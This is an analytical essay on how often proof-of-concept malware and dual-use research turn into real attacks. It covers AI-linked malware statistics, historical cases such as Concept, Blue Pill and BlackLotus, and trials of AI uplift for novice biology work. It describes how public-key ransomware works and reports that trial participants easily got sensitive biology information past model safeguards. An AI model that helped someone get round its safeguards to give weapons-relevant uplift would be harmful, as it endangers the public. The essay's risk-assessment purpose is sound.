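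FunkSec switches off Windows' built-in antivirus program, deletes Windows' backup copies and replaces the desktop wallpaper with a ransom note. Its developers built all eight versions between 1 and 6 January 2025, under working names including "Darkzone" and "Darkfunk". Unit 42 thinks this pace suggests help from a language model. It may, but a programmer could easily work this fast without one by changing a few settings and rebuilding the program each time. Other research teams have judged FunkSec to be partly machine-written, which is better evidence.

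Recipe Lister, the most widespread of the twelve files, turned up at more than 50 organisations and set off over 9,600 alerts, although Unit 42 says that the company's software blocked it every time. It carried a valid-looking digital signature, which at first helped it avoid detection. It was included in the study because of its branding.

### How far to trust the 3 percent

The biggest problem is that Unit 42 published its study in August 2026, but its records of customers' computers stop in June 2025. Any sample that appeared after the records end automatically counted as unseen. The study's examples of demonstration code include AI-powered ransomware with a ransom address from Bitcoin's earliest days. That description fits PromptLock, which ESET announced in August 2025, two months after the cutoff. The attack involving Slopoly, the break-in that Huntress investigated and the misuse of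 ARTEX all happened even later.

Unit 42 does not give the age of each sample, so nobody outside the company can correct for this. The effect could be large. The rate among files that could have been seen is about 6 percent if only half of the 405 existed by June 2025, and about 12 percent if only a quarter did. Some of those files would have been only a few weeks old when the records stopped.

Counting files is also misleading when one family supplies two thirds of the sightings. A standard margin-of-error calculation for 12 out of 405 gives a range of about 2 to 5 percent, but it assumes the twelve cases are independent. FunkSec's eight files probably came from one group in one week. If the group had built only one version, the count would have been 5 files out of 398, or 1.3 percent.

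A rate by family would be more useful, but Unit 42 does not report how many families the other 393 files belong to. If each file were its own family, the rate would still be 1.3 percent, the lowest possible figure. If the files formed 95 families, all different from the five already seen, it would be 5 percent.

The rate also depends on what counts as AI malware. If we exclude files whose connection to AI is unexplained or only a matter of branding, eight or nine of the twelve remain, from FunkSec and perhaps Oyster. The denominator should then exclude branded files too, but Unit 42 does not say how many there were. Unit 42 does not describe any of the twelve as querying a model while running, so its records contain no sign of AI-calling malware in use, though APT28 used PROMPTSTEAL against targets in Ukraine.

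A single company's customers are a limited sample of possible victims. Suppose the company protects one organisation in ten and an attacker attacks five organisations at random. The chance that at least one is a customer is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. If the attacker attacks 50 organisations, the chance is over 99 percent. Records like Unit 42's are therefore likely to include mass campaigns such as Recipe Lister but often miss espionage against a few chosen targets.

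Searching by hash makes the test even stricter, because changing a single character in a file gives it a completely different hash. The search would miss a demonstration that a criminal had copied and slightly altered, as well as malware whose builder gives each copy new names and settings, as Slopoly's may have done. The 3 percent figure covers only these exact files, so it is of little use for estimating how often somebody used the same techniques.

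Most of these problems make the rate underestimate how often AI-linked samples are used. But if the question is about malware in which AI does some of the work, the branded files and the repeated FunkSec versions inflate the rate. A forecast that starts from 3 percent should allow for a wide range around it. Unit 42's broader finding, that most AI-linked files in public collections are demonstrations, tests or branding, is better supported because it also rests on what the analysts found in the files and their upload histories.

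### What each investigator can and cannot see

Public collections overrepresent demonstrations because their makers want others to see them, and defenders upload the same files again to test their products. A careful criminal has good reason to keep a working tool off VirusTotal, where antivirus companies would soon learn to recognise it.

Public collections can greatly underrepresent working attack tools. If 80 percent of 1,000 demonstrations and 10 percent of 100 working attack tools end up in a public collection, it holds 800 demonstrations and 10 attack tools. Attack tools then make up about 1 percent of the collection but about 9 percent of what exists.

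Companies that investigate break-ins have the opposite bias, since they rarely see programs that nobody used. Kutscher (2026) writes in *M-Trends 2026* that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI". Mandiant did see some AI-assisted theft. For example, a program called QUIETVAULT looked for AI tools on victims' computers and used them to search for configuration files. There is good evidence that most break-ins still result from ordinary human and technical failures. But investigators often cannot tell whether a model helped write a convincing phishing message or a competent script, so AI's share of the work may be larger than it looks.

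Some attacks leave little evidence. Mandiant describes intruders who work almost entirely from network equipment and the software that runs virtual machines, where ordinary security programs usually cannot run. Break-ins involving one backdoor, BRICKSTORM, went undiscovered for an average of 393 days, while many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days. AI agents that run on an attacker's own server are similarly hard to spot, because the victim's computers receive commands but never the AI program itself.

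Even for software flaws, researchers' knowledge of attacks depends on who is looking for them. The US government's catalogue added 245 exploited flaws in 2025, while VulnCheck identified 884. Mosk found that the first evidence of exploitation typically appeared on the day of publication for flaws in the Glasswing firms' products, but 175 days after it for flaws in Chinese products. After 90 days, the Chinese products looked about a third as likely to be exploited as the Glasswing firms'. By October 2026, they looked about two thirds as likely. Much of the early difference came from slower detection.

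AI companies can see attempts that never produce a file or a victim, but only those made by their own users. The share of these users' accounts that are banned would not measure the rate of misuse, because stricter monitoring would raise that share even if users' behavior did not change.

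## Comparing it with earlier proof-of-concept malware

Exploitation statistics suggest that most demonstrations never hurt anyone, but the statistics don't help much in identifying the exceptions. Older malware is more useful for that, because enough time has passed to know what became of it. Eight famous demonstrations that predate AI malware can be compared in four pairs. The two in each pair had something in common, but one led to a real threat and the other stayed rare or unused.

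### Viruses for documents and phones

A macro is a small program stored inside a document, usually to automate a chore. O'Reilly's *Macro Viruses* reports that in the 1980s researchers discussed viruses made of macros, and that the antivirus industry was puzzled when none spread widely in Lotus 1-2-3 or WordPerfect, popular office programs of the time. Virus Bulletin's *Macro Viruses* (1999) suggests one reason for Lotus was that users would have seen the infection happening on their screens.

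In December 1994, researcher Joel McNamara wrote two demonstration viruses, one for Microsoft Word and one for Excel. Concept, the first macro virus to spread among the public, appeared in the summer of 1995 and soon became the most widespread virus up to that time.

The macro virus Concept did almost nothing to its victims. Trend Micro's *20 Years of Macro Malware* says it displayed a box containing the number 1 and an "OK" button. One of its macros held only a comment, "That's enough to prove my point". An examiner who had only the file would have called it a proof of concept, and would have been right about the intent but badly wrong about what would happen next. CIAC's *Winword Macro Viruses*, a bulletin from the US Department of Energy's incident response team, listed it as a "working demo", but among six macro viruses that were already spreading, two of them damaging.

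Concept spread because people shared documents far more often than programs. Some Microsoft CDs even shipped with the virus. It was also easy to imitate, since macros used a form of Basic, a language for beginners. The technique lasted for decades. *In the Beginning was the Word* (Martin, 2016) reports that Microsoft added a way to block macros to Office 2016 because macro malware was rising again. In 2022 Microsoft began blocking macros in downloaded files by default, and many criminals switched to other kinds of attachment.

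Cabir was the equivalent for phones. A group of virus writers called 29A sent it to antivirus companies in June 2004 as a demonstration. It spread over Bluetooth between phones running the Symbian operating system, so the next victim had to be within about ten metres and accept the file. Cabir still escaped and caused small outbreaks in several countries, including one at the 2005 athletics world championships in Helsinki, where the crowded stadium put many phones within range. A successor, Commwarrior, could also spread by picture message. Neither affected phones nearly as much as Concept had affected Word.

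Nobody was making money from Concept or Cabir, so profit cannot explain the difference. Concept's victims spread it through their ordinary work, whereas Cabir's victims had to be near an infected phone and agree to install a file.

Symbian has since disappeared from the market, and Cabir with it. Most criminals who attack phones now disguise malware as a useful app, which can steal bank logins without spreading by itself. But some later malware again used one phone to infect others. FluBot, which European police disrupted in 2022, texted malicious links to more people from infected Android phones. Cabir itself had poor prospects, but it would have been wrong to predict that no criminal would use phones this way.

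### Ransomware, Spectre and Meltdown

In 1989, an attacker used a program called the AIDS Trojan to scramble the names of victims' files and demand that they mail money to an address in Panama. The attack failed technically because the program contained the key for unscrambling the names, so an analyst could find it. Young and Yung (2017), in *Cryptovirology*, describe how their 1996 conference paper solved this problem for the attacker.

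Their method uses a pair of keys, a public one that can only lock and a private one that unlocks. The attacker puts the public key in the malware and keeps the private one. On each victim's computer, the malware generates a random key, encrypts the files with it, locks that key with the public key and erases the unlocked copy. The victim sends the locked key to the attacker with the payment, and the attacker unlocks it and sends it back. Even analysts who take the malware apart completely won't find anything that recovers the files, and one victim's key cannot decrypt another's files.

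Criminals were using public-key encryption against real victims by 2006, in a program called Gpcode, but the idea did not become a large business until CryptoLocker in 2013. Young and Yung had assumed that victims would pay with electronic money, but Kaspersky's *The ransomware saga* points out that no such money existed yet. From 2007 to 2010, the criminals who prospered used "blockers", which lock the screen without encrypting the files.

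Bitcoin deserves much of the credit it usually gets for what happened next, but it had been available since 2009, and early ransomware didn't depend on it. SpiderOak's *The History of Ransomware* describes Reveton, which in 2012 was already collecting fake police fines through prepaid cash vouchers, and CryptoLocker accepted vouchers as well as bitcoin. Vouchers were enough to collect a few hundred dollars from a home user. Hollywood Presbyterian Medical Center, which later paid $17,000 in bitcoin, would probably have had much more trouble sending that amount in vouchers. Anonymous payment probably determined how large ransomware could grow more than whether it could start. Criminals also needed a way to reach enough victims, and by 2013 they could rent networks of hijacked computers to send the emails.

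Many experts had dismissed the danger. Young and Yung recall that some people insisted encrypting files gave an attacker no advantage over deleting them, while others were sure no victim would pay. A reviewer of their 2004 book said it had "little practical use" for people who studied malware seriously.

Spectre and Meltdown were also discovered by researchers and caused much more alarm at first. They are flaws in how processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next. A wrong guess leaves traces in the processor's short-term memory. A malicious program can read those traces by timing its own operations, and gradually work out other programs' data. When researchers announced the flaws in January 2018, most of the world's computers had at least one of them.

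Sample code for exploiting the Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws appeared immediately after their disclosure in January 2018. Within weeks, antivirus testers had collected more than a hundred files that used it, mostly tests. In 2021 a researcher found working Spectre exploits on VirusTotal that seemed to come from a commercial toolkit for penetration testers. PromptLock similarly turned out to be an academic prototype rather than criminal ransomware. As of 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed an attack on real victims using Meltdown or Spectre.

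Chip and software makers had about six months' private warning and released fixes quickly, which must have helped. But researchers kept finding new variants for years, so the fixes cannot be the whole explanation. Reading memory this way is also slow and prone to errors, and the attacker must already be running a program on the victim's computer. An attacker with that access can usually just copy the passwords saved in the browser. On a cloud server where several customers share a processor, however, a customer who wants to read another's data has no such easy alternative.

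### Hiding beneath the operating system

Malware that runs beneath the operating system can interfere with the information an antivirus program receives. In 2006 researchers demonstrated two ways to run malware at this level. John Heasman showed how to hide a rootkit, malware that conceals its own presence, in the firmware that starts a computer. Joanna Rutkowska used a hypervisor, software that runs entire operating systems as if each had its own computer. Her program, Blue Pill, moved a running copy of Windows into a virtual machine without a restart, putting Windows under the hypervisor's control. Rutkowska (2006) presented this in *Subverting Vista Kernel For Fun And Profit* as a way to create "undetectable malware".

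Blue Pill seemed to have good prospects. eWeek's *Time to Take Your Blue Pill* reports that Rutkowska rebuilt the program and offered it as a free download in August 2007. Another eWeek article predicted that Blue Pill would "have its day in the sun" once people adopted Windows Vista, and cited a security expert who had already seen malware authors discussing the technique on underground sites.

In *Going Three Levels Beyond Kernel Rootkits*, a 2009 interview with Tom's Hardware, Rutkowska said that ordinary rootkits in the kernel, the core of the operating system, were working "just fine" because antivirus products were so bad at stopping them. Organised crime therefore had "little incentive" to move to something much more complex. She also noted that malware often needs to survive only a few days or weeks to do its job.

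She seems to have been right. Malware Analysis Space (2025), a personal blog, reports no known case of a publicly confirmed, widely deployed rootkit of this kind with the stealth of the early demonstrations. This is weak evidence, and the wording leaves room for a few covert uses by spies. These rootkits are also designed to go unnoticed, so some uses may have been missed. But if the technique had become popular with criminals, some public trace of it would probably have appeared in nearly twenty years.

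Firmware malware did reach real victims. In 2011, criminals used a program called Mebromi to attack an older type of firmware. In 2015, McAfee found a rootkit for UEFI, the modern type, in files leaked from Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spyware to governments (Bisson, 2018). ESET (2018) then discovered LoJax, the first UEFI rootkit known to have infected a victim, and attributed it to APT28 (also called Sednit), the group that later used PROMPTSTEAL. The targets were a few government organisations in the Balkans and in Central and Eastern Europe.

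LoJax could survive a new hard disk as well as a reinstalled operating system. That helps a spy who wants to read a ministry's documents for years far more than a thief who will be gone in a week. The attackers saved themselves some work by altering a legitimate anti-theft program already designed to survive a change of disk, and by using a driver from a free utility to reach the firmware.

BlackLotus, a bootkit that bypasses Secure Boot, brought this kind of malware to the criminal market. Its seller had been advertising it for $5,000 since at least 6 October 2022. ESET (2023) examined real samples and confirmed the advertised features, which buyers had reason to suspect were a scam. BlackLotus exploits a flaw known as Baton Drop, which Microsoft fixed in January 2022. A public proof of concept followed that August, and ESET thinks the developer probably just adapted that code, without needing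 to understand it deeply. If so, it took about two months to turn a public exploit into a commercial product, although Binarly notes with some surprise that bootkits had existed for more than ten years before this one appeared in real use.

Microsoft's fix had not removed the danger, because old boot files with the flaw still carried valid signatures and Microsoft had not added them to the list of files that computers should refuse. BlackLotus used its own copies of these files. In October 2026, nearly five years after the fix, Kaspersky's *New BlackX UEFI bootkit exploiting Baton Drop* described another bootkit that used the same flaw.

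In 2025, ESET found the HybridPetya ransomware on VirusTotal, including a version that could bypass Secure Boot on outdated computers. ESET saw no sign of attacks. Microsoft had revoked the vulnerable file in January 2025, before the first samples appeared, but that may not be why there were no signs of attacks, since HybridPetya may have been a researcher's demonstration that nobody ever meant to use.

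LoJax and BlackLotus show that firmware and boot-level attacks are real, but these attacks remain tools for specialists. Even BlackLotus had few users when ESET wrote about it.

### Generators and cars

The Aurora test of 2007 showed that someone could wreck heavy machinery by sending commands to it. A generator has to turn in step with the grid. Testers working for the US Department of Homeland Security opened the circuit breakers of a 27-ton generator long enough for it to slip out of step, then reconnected it, which subjected it to enormous twisting forces. MuckRock's *Aurora* reports that the test lasted three minutes and took almost a year to plan. A video made public that September shows the generator jolting violently and pieces of its coupling flying off. Energy Central's *Do we still need to worry about a big cyberattack* says people started to think that a huge, crippling outage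 was almost inevitable.

Whether attackers went on to use Aurora's technique depends on how broadly one defines it. If it means using computers to damage industrial machinery, Stuxnet was doing that to Iranian centrifuges by 2009. But investigators later traced early work on Stuxnet to 2005, so its makers can't have got the idea from the video. A government may have secretly started building a working weapon before the technique is first demonstrated in public.

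On 17 December 2016, Russian attackers used the malware CRASHOVERRIDE, also called Industroyer, to disrupt the power grid through a substation in the Kyiv region. OT Security Notes (2026) puts the loss at about 200 megawatts for an hour, roughly a fifth of the city's consumption. *Anatomy of an attack* (2019) calls the direct effects "rather unimpressive" given what the malware might have done. Dragos thinks the attackers were attempting something worse. They also tried to disable protective relays, which disconnect equipment when something goes wrong, but failed. An examiner who judged the attackers' intent by the one-hour blackout would have underestimated it. Dragos' *CRASHOVERRIDE* also warned that the malware was a framework its makers could adapt for other grids. According to UC Santa Cruz (2024), a second attack, combining physical and cyber methods, was intended to take down Ukraine's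 grid in the early months of the present war.

There is no well-confirmed attack on the narrowest definition, which is throwing a generator out of step with the grid. Control Global's *Aurora is being ignored despite attacks and incidents* (2020) asserts that there have been some, but it is one industry blog's view and lacks independent confirmation. A later article on the same site, *18 years later*, argues that the weakness is still there and that network monitoring would not detect an attack because no malware is involved. That is a fair reason to give the lack of confirmed cases less weight than usual.

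In the best-known demonstration on cars, in July 2015, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep over the mobile network while a journalist drove it on a motorway, and cut its power from miles away. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles within days, and the mobile operator blocked the route the researchers had used. Academics had done something similar to another car in 2011, but they didn't name the model and had far less effect on the industry.

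By 2025 there was no publicly confirmed case of a criminal or spy hijacking a moving car in this way. Quick repairs fixed the Jeep's vulnerability, but other cars have had different ones, so motive seems to explain the absence of attacks better. Russia was fighting Ukraine and had an obvious use for a blackout. Car thieves want the car intact, and they can already get it by relaying the signal from a key or plugging a device into the wiring. Someone who wants to kill a particular driver has many simpler methods.

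### What made the difference

The table gives the dates for all eight cases. Each date of first use is when the earliest publicly known use happened or became known, so the actual first use may have been earlier.

| Technique | Demonstration | First known use on victims | Wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro viruses | 1994 | 1995 | From 1995 |
| Ransomware with public-key encryption | 1996 | By 2006 | From 2013 |
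| Computer attacks that damage machinery | 2007 (Aurora) | By 2009 (Stuxnet) | None |
| Firmware rootkits and bootkits for modern PCs | 2006 (older firmware) | 2018 (LoJax) | None, but on sale from 2022 |
| Blue Pill | 2006 | None confirmed | None |
| Phone worms spread by Bluetooth | 2004 | 2004 | None, small outbreaks only |
| Remote hijacking of moving cars | 2011, then 2015 | None confirmed | None |
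| Spectre and Meltdown | 2018 | None confirmed | None |

Profit seems to matter much more for whether a technique becomes a lasting industry, as ransomware did, than for whether anybody uses it at all. The Concept virus earned nothing, and LoJax was used for spying.

Fast fixes don't explain why most of these techniques went unused either. They helped prevent misuse of the Jeep hack and of Spectre and Meltdown. But criminals ignored Blue Pill even though nobody fixed it in 2007, and BlackLotus found buyers even though it used an attack that Microsoft had officially fixed months earlier.

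Poor reliability explains much of Cabir's failure and part of Spectre's, but attackers will tolerate a surprising amount of it when the target is valuable enough. For example, attackers kept targeting Ukraine's grid after CRASHOVERRIDE's relay attack failed.

The existence of a simpler method is the best single explanation for why attackers don't adopt a proof of concept, since it fits Blue Pill, Spectre, Meltdown and the hijacked Jeep. It is also easy to misuse, because a simpler method rules out a harder one only if it gets the attacker the same thing. People who said in the 1990s that encrypting files was no better than deleting them made this mistake, since deleting files gives the victim no reason to pay.

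### Blue Pill's strange relative

A recent case casts some doubt on these explanations. Denuvo is software that stops people from copying video games. For years it was so hard to defeat that hardly anyone tried. According to Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass*, apparently only two people were actively trying to crack it between 2020 and 2025, and most protected games stayed uncracked.

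In December 2025 a group called MKDev published a proof of concept that put a hypervisor beneath Windows to intercept Denuvo's checks. Others adapted it, and by the spring of 2026 pirates were distributing new games on the day they came out. Players had to install the hypervisor themselves and switch off almost all of Windows' low-level security features.

MKDev's hypervisor uses the same basic trick as Rutkowska's Blue Pill, running underneath Windows to deceive the software above it. Criminals had left this trick alone for almost twenty years, and then it went from proof of concept to routine use in about four months. But the players agree to it, so it isn't operational use against them, and nothing suggests that MKDev took the idea from Rutkowska.

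Profit does not explain this, because pirates generally give the games away. Fixes don't either, because Windows' defences would have interfered if the players had not turned them off. The easier-method explanation still holds and can now be stated more precisely. Ordinary rootkits were still good enough for criminals, but the pirates' ordinary methods had almost stopped working. A technique can go unused for years until somebody's easier option stops working, and then spread very quickly because the hard research is already public.

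The case also shows the risk of defining a technique too narrowly. Kaspersky's *ESXi ransomware* (2026) covers criminals who attack the hypervisors that run companies' servers. They break into existing hypervisors, so they don't need to install their own. Someone who predicted in 2009 that Blue Pill would stay unused could have been right and still have left those servers unprepared for this kind of attack.

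### How much of this is hindsight

This section covers eight cases that people remember, mostly because they were dramatic. Suppose researchers publish 1,000 demonstrations and 20 lead to real threats, a rate of 2 percent. If people remember half of those 20 but only 1 percent of the other 980, the famous cases will include about ten that led to threats and ten that did not, which makes the odds look even. The four-and-four split in this section also results from selection, so we can't use it to estimate how often demonstrations lead to attacks.

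Explanations of why some demonstrations led to real attacks could also be wrong because they leave out the forgotten ones. Ransomware alone doesn't show that criminals will eventually adopt any profitable technique. Testing that would require collecting techniques that looked profitable but that criminals never adopted, and few people have written histories of those.

With several explanations to choose from, one can also explain almost any outcome afterwards. If Blue Pill had become common, the obvious explanation would be that criminals want free, nearly invisible malware. If ransomware had remained an academic idea, people could say that victims would never pay. The best protection against this is to look at what people predicted beforehand. Rutkowska's 2009 forecast is impressive because she had every reason to promote her own invention, yet she gave a specific reason why criminals would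 not bother with it. Young and Yung's warning was right about the method and the form of payment, but it would have been little help in deciding whether to prepare for 1998 or 2013.

### A checklist of predictors

The questions below are based on a few famous cases rather than a statistical sample, so an examiner can use them to adjust an estimate above or below a base rate but not to calculate a probability. They concern the technique, and most would have the same answer even if the artifact being examined had never worked.

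- Can attackers already get the same thing more easily? Blue Pill stayed unused because ordinary rootkits were good enough. PROMPTFLUX does badly here too, since viruses could rewrite themselves long before AI. The thing has to be truly the same, which is where ransomware's sceptics went wrong.
- Is the easier method about to stop working? Game pirates took up hypervisors after their usual methods had nearly failed.
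- Who gains, and how much? Ransomware could pay thousands of criminals, so it grew into an industry. LoJax suited a few spies with a few targets. Concept is a reminder that some people will release a virus for no gain at all.
- What else does the attacker need, and is anybody building it? In 1996 the missing piece was electronic money. The people building it had their own reasons, and ransomware was not one of them.
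- How much has to go right for each new victim? Cabir needed a nearby phone and a cooperative owner, while Concept needed only someone to open a document.
- Has anybody turned it into something that less skilled people can buy or run? BlackLotus was on sale about two months after the exploit code became public.
- Have defenders removed the weakness or only issued a fix? Baton Drop was still useful to the makers of BlackX years after Microsoft's update.
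- Would anybody notice an attack? If not, as may be true of Aurora and Blue Pill, a clean record should reassure an examiner less.

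## Learning from dual-use research warnings

Dual-use research is work done for good ends that could also help someone do harm, such as finding a way to make a virus deadlier. Someone who finds a software flaw can usually wait for its maker to fix it before publishing, but a biologist with such a finding has nobody to ask for a fix. Since 2001, several dual-use results have led to warnings that terrorists or hostile states would copy them. There is no publicly known attack based on any of the five best-known examples, so they are a good test of how much can be inferred when a warning is followed by years without a known attack.

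### Five warnings

In February 2001, Australian researchers trying to control wild mice with a contraceptive reported that they had accidentally made a lethal mousepox virus. The virus killed even vaccinated mice, according to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. People worried that somebody could alter smallpox, a related virus, in a similar way and defeat the human vaccine. Harris, in *Dual-Use Threats*, thinks few people outside the field would have noticed the paper if terrorists had not attacked the United States seven months later.

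In 2002 a team led by Eckard Wimmer at Stony Brook University announced that it had built infectious poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, using DNA bought by mail. Governments had hoped to keep some viruses away from terrorists by eradicating them and locking up the remaining stocks, but that would no longer be enough if people could rebuild a virus from a computer file. The US government set up an advisory board, which in 2007 identified seven types of dual-use research. Many companies that sell made-to-order DNA also began checking orders for dangerous sequences.

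The loudest dispute concerned H5N1 bird flu, which has killed about half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spreads between people. *Dual-Use Life Science Research and Biosecurity in the 21st Century* (Suk, Vogel and Ozin) recounts that in September 2011 scientists announced a modified version that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The advisory board asked two research teams not to publish their methods, and flu researchers paused this kind of experiment for about a year. The board changed its mind after seeing revised papers, and both appeared in 2012.

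The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) attributes several key US policies to the dispute. Officials kept revising those policies. Wolinetz (2024) told a Senate committee that the White House ordered one review after a series of safety and security incidents in 2014.

US rules on dual-use research had a large gap. In 2018 a Canadian team published its synthesis of horsepox, a virus that no longer seems to exist in nature. NTI pointed out that the rules did not apply because a US company had funded the work privately and the team did it in Canada. They would probably not have applied to a federally funded American team either, because horsepox was not on the list of agents they covered. The Pandora Report (2024) agrees about the biosecurity rules but argues that ordinary laboratory safety rules would probably have led to a review.

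The horsepox work again raised fears about smallpox. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar, told ContagionLive that the methods were "directly applicable" to making smallpox. But he considered the danger less immediate than that of the H5N1 work, because horsepox itself does not harm people.

The fifth warning involved AI. In 2022, researchers at a small American drug company reported that they had set their drug-design model to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. It proposed 40,000 in six hours, none of which the researchers made. The figure still appears in news coverage such as MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), which adds that many scientists consider today's safeguards sufficient.

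This was the furthest of the five from a weapon. A chemist would still have to make any molecule on the list, and existing nerve agents are already deadly enough for any terrorist. The model therefore gave attackers more options at a stage where they already had enough.

Scientists did adopt some of these techniques. In 2020, for example, Swiss researchers rebuilt the new coronavirus for study within weeks of its sequence being published. Building viruses from synthetic DNA, once a sensation, is now an ordinary research method, so a lack of imitators cannot explain the absence of attacks.

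### Tacit knowledge

One explanation is that attackers lack tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that is hard to write down. Scientists leave much of what they know out of a written method, sometimes because they don't realise they know it. Kathleen Vogel, a scholar of biological weapons policy, interviewed the Stony Brook scientists about the poliovirus experiment. She found that one preparation the experiment depended on often failed even for experts, and that newcomers learned it by working beside someone who could already do it.

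In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley supports this explanation with an example from the Soviet weapons programme. A Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent detailed instructions and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The factory needed five years to produce the weapon. Its staff could not fill gaps in their knowledge until the designers came to work with them, and they then spent three more years adapting the process to local equipment and conditions. Ouagrham-Gormley argues that teams hold some of the necessary knowledge collectively, so it disappears when the team breaks up.

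This is strong evidence about industrial weapons production, but weaker evidence about a small group that would accept a crude result and does not need to match someone else's design.

The usual example of a small group is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult. The cult recruited scientists and had access to hundreds of millions of dollars, according to CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center. Its 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people, far fewer than such an attack in a crowded, enclosed place could have. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* treats the cult as a case study in missing know-how.

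Aum clearly shows that money and scientists are not enough, but it is less clear that the cult failed for lack of tacit knowledge. Sarin is a chemical, and Aum had already killed eight people with it in Matsumoto in 1994. The subway batch was poor partly because the cult made it in a hurry, expecting a police raid. The cult's biological attacks are better evidence, because it tried several times to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin and is not known to have hurt anyone. Poor choices and secrecy also contributed to those failures.

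The 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States, fit the explanation well. The FBI concluded that the sender was an army scientist who had worked with anthrax for many years, although he died before any trial. But the letters also point to a second explanation, which is that most people who could carry out such an attack don't want to, and those who do want to kill usually have easier weapons. Many other people had similar training and did nothing of the kind. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare.

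### Whether AI can supply the missing knowledge

If the need for know-how protects us, a chatbot that answers questions at every step might remove that protection. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think the barrier was never very strong. They cite a Norwegian extremist who taught himself the difficult chemistry needed to make a bomb, and argue that a model can explain in words most of what such a project requires. They questioned three models from 2024 about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA and judged the guidance accurate. However, nobody followed that guidance in a laboratory, so the test covers only the part that tacit-knowledge theorists already consider easy.

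Ouagrham-Gormley replies that a novice cannot tell when a model is wrong. She adds that the user has to adapt even perfect instructions to the water, equipment and materials at hand.

OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, but nobody knew whether a novice could turn such answers into laboratory work. The largest public trial was run to find out, according to an organiser's account published by METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for eight weeks in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025.

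The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training but no written methods or teacher, and had to work out which materials to request. The people who judged their results didn't know who had used AI.

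Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the internet group. Forecasters had expected a much larger effect, with median forecasts of 27 percent for the AI group and 12 percent for the internet group.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95 percent range for the AI group's chance of finishing runs from about a quarter of the other group's to 2.6 times it. The partial results slightly favour AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. It also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that the AI group's success rate was 1.4 times the other group's, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, but they chose that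 analysis after seeing how few people had finished. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

AI helped far more when the work stayed on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of hard biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use several models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Experts without AI were scored on four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices were making the results worse. Almost 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

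This trial was smaller, with 57 participants, and they knew whether they had AI. A ratio can also make a gain from a low starting point look large. For example, a rise from 5 to 21 percent is about fourfold but still leaves four in five answers wrong. Even so, the gap between the two trials is too wide for these details to explain. The obvious interpretation is that AI supplied the written knowledge but the novices still lacked practical knowledge.

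Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the laboratory trial's chat transcripts and notebooks to test whether laboratory skill was the main obstacle. One core task began with choosing materials and a method, which needed no manual skill. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, and only 12 of them completed the task, which suggested that skill was the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that many had requested the right materials along with wrong ones and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had started their last attempt with a combination that could work.

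The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore 12 out of 29 (41 percent), not 12 out of 56 (21 percent). The higher figure may overstate the ability of novices in general, since people who made the right choice may also have been more careful in the lab. But by this measure, much of the blame for the failures belongs to bad advice rather than poor lab technique.

The finding partly supports Ouagrham-Gormley, because novices did follow wrong advice without noticing. It also weakens her case that the barrier will last, because new models bring better advice, even though they don't improve muscle memory. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

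In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue against treating tacit knowledge as one thing. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They believe the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. The laboratory trial offers mixed support for their view. Many beginners learned to grow cells, but only 9 of 153 finished the core tasks in eight weeks, even though they had a better laboratory than most terrorists could get.

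People with some training may be a greater concern than novices. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that they would gain more from AI because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers, though it calls the evidence on laboratory help mixed. Hong and colleagues found no sign that experience changed the effect of AI help, but nearly all their participants were beginners, so the study had little chance of detecting a difference.

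AI companies run their own planning trials. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one in which Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without an unrestricted version of its model. An outside firm graded the plans. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it could no longer confidently rule out that its best models would help people with basic scientific training acquire such a weapon, so it added protections as a precaution.

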